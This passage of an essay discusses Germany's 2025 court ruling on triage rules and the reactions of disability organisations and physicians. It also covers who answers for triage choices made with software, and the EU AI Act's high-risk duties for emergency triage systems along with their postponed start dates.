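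The court ruled on the division of powers, not on whether the rules were good or whether doctors may withdraw treatment in favour of someone else. Both sides nevertheless responded as if much more were at stake. In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the medical chamber of Bremen welcomed the decision under a headline about doctors' freedom to choose treatment. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners pointed out that the court had not examined the substance of the rules, and they asked the states to agree immediately on uniform protection.

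The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still stands, so the states now have to meet it. In its reply to Catrin Wahlen's parliamentary question *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), Berlin's government said that all 16 states needed the same rules and promised to work on a common draft. Asked what applied in the meantime, it named no interim rule and said that Berlin had no such shortage. The Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the minutes of the state health ministers' June meeting, lists a uniform approach to triage on the agenda.

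In its April 2026 *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, says that Germany's states must not leave the limits on triage to medical societies or individual doctors, because protection from discrimination is not a medical skill. Doctors would still make the final decision in each case, within those limits. The alliance also asks for at least as large a role in drafting the law as the medical societies have.

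It also wants to keep the ban on withdrawing treatment and to forbid doctors from comparing the survival chances of patients who have a real prospect of surviving. These demands would protect people whose chances doctors tend to underestimate. But if five such patients need two beds, doctors must choose among them in some other way, most obviously by lottery or order of arrival. The physicians rejected both as unprofessional. The two groups therefore disagree about the ordering itself, and more accurate forecasts would settle only part of their dispute.

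The German case shows unusually clearly that a triage rule's authority is separate from its content. A developer who programmed section 5c into a hospital system in 2023 would have been following a statute. Two years later, the court treated that statute as if it had never been in force, although the patients, the forecasts and the reasons for the rule had not changed.

### Who answers for the choice?

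People often want a human in charge of triage because someone must be able to explain the choice and answer for it. A family whose father waited too long can ask the surgeon why and dispute her reason. If the reason was bad, a court or medical board can punish her, for instance by revoking her licence, but it can't punish a program that way.

Real surgeons have hidden defaults too, but this argument compares software with an ideal one. A doctor who unconsciously assumes that a disabled patient will do badly may sincerely say she went by prognosis. In the field, someone may have already ranked the farmer at the gate, where nobody had to give him a medical reason. Such defaults can last for years because nobody can rerun the same morning with the uniforms swapped to see whether the surgeon would choose differently.

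Developers can test software this way by rerunning a thousand cases with one fact changed and counting how often the order changes. But outsiders rarely get the kind of access that let researchers find the bias in the US care-management score, and they can no longer test the version of ChatGPT Health that missed half the emergencies. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't replace these tests, because the principles it states may not predict its choices well.

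Having a person approve each decision may add little. If software ranks 60 casualties and an officer has ten minutes to check the list, she has ten seconds for each one. She can catch an obvious mistake, but she can't reconsider whose claim is stronger, and she may take the blame for a priority she never chose. To be truly accountable, she would need to know the rule and be able to change or suspend it.

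An accountable system therefore needs an identifiable body that has adopted the ordering and can defend it, though a human doesn't have to decide every patient's case. This requirement is a problem for voting by learned models. If the prisoner's family asks why he waited, the hospital could answer that the averaged answers of 1.3 million people put him last. That answer describes a procedure some people would consider fair, but it gives no reason for the order, and perhaps none of the respondents held that exact ordering. A board that had examined the averaged weights and adopted them for stated reasons could give the family those reasons, and could also admit that it had been wrong.

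Written records help with both human and machine decisions. The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants doctors to record the facts and assumptions behind each decision, and wants hospitals to appoint trained representatives who watch for stereotypes. A software log could record the forecast, the version of the rule and any human override, which would show whether the hospital followed its rule. The body that adopted the rule would still have to judge whether it should be followed.

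### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, along with software that sorts emergency calls or dispatches ambulances. The Act permits such systems but imposes duties on the companies that supply them and the hospitals that use them.

Suppliers must assess and reduce risks, document the system, make it log events automatically, test its accuracy and check the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. This requirement might have exposed the problem with the US score much sooner, because its supplier would have had to state that it was using medical spending as a measure of medical need.

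The supplier must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Public hospitals must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. A patient seriously affected by a decision can ask the hospital to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

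These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that July, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency triage. For AI in products that already need safety approval, which under the original Act include many medical devices, they are due to apply from 2 August 2028.

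The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so it is less clear how the Act treats a general chatbot that people happen to ask whether they should go to hospital. The Act also doesn't prescribe an order of treatment. A hospital could meet these duties with "greatest gain", "sickest first" or a lottery, as long as the rule broke no other law. Systems used exclusively for military purposes fall outside the Act, so it would not apply to software that an army built only to rank A, B and C in its own field hospital.
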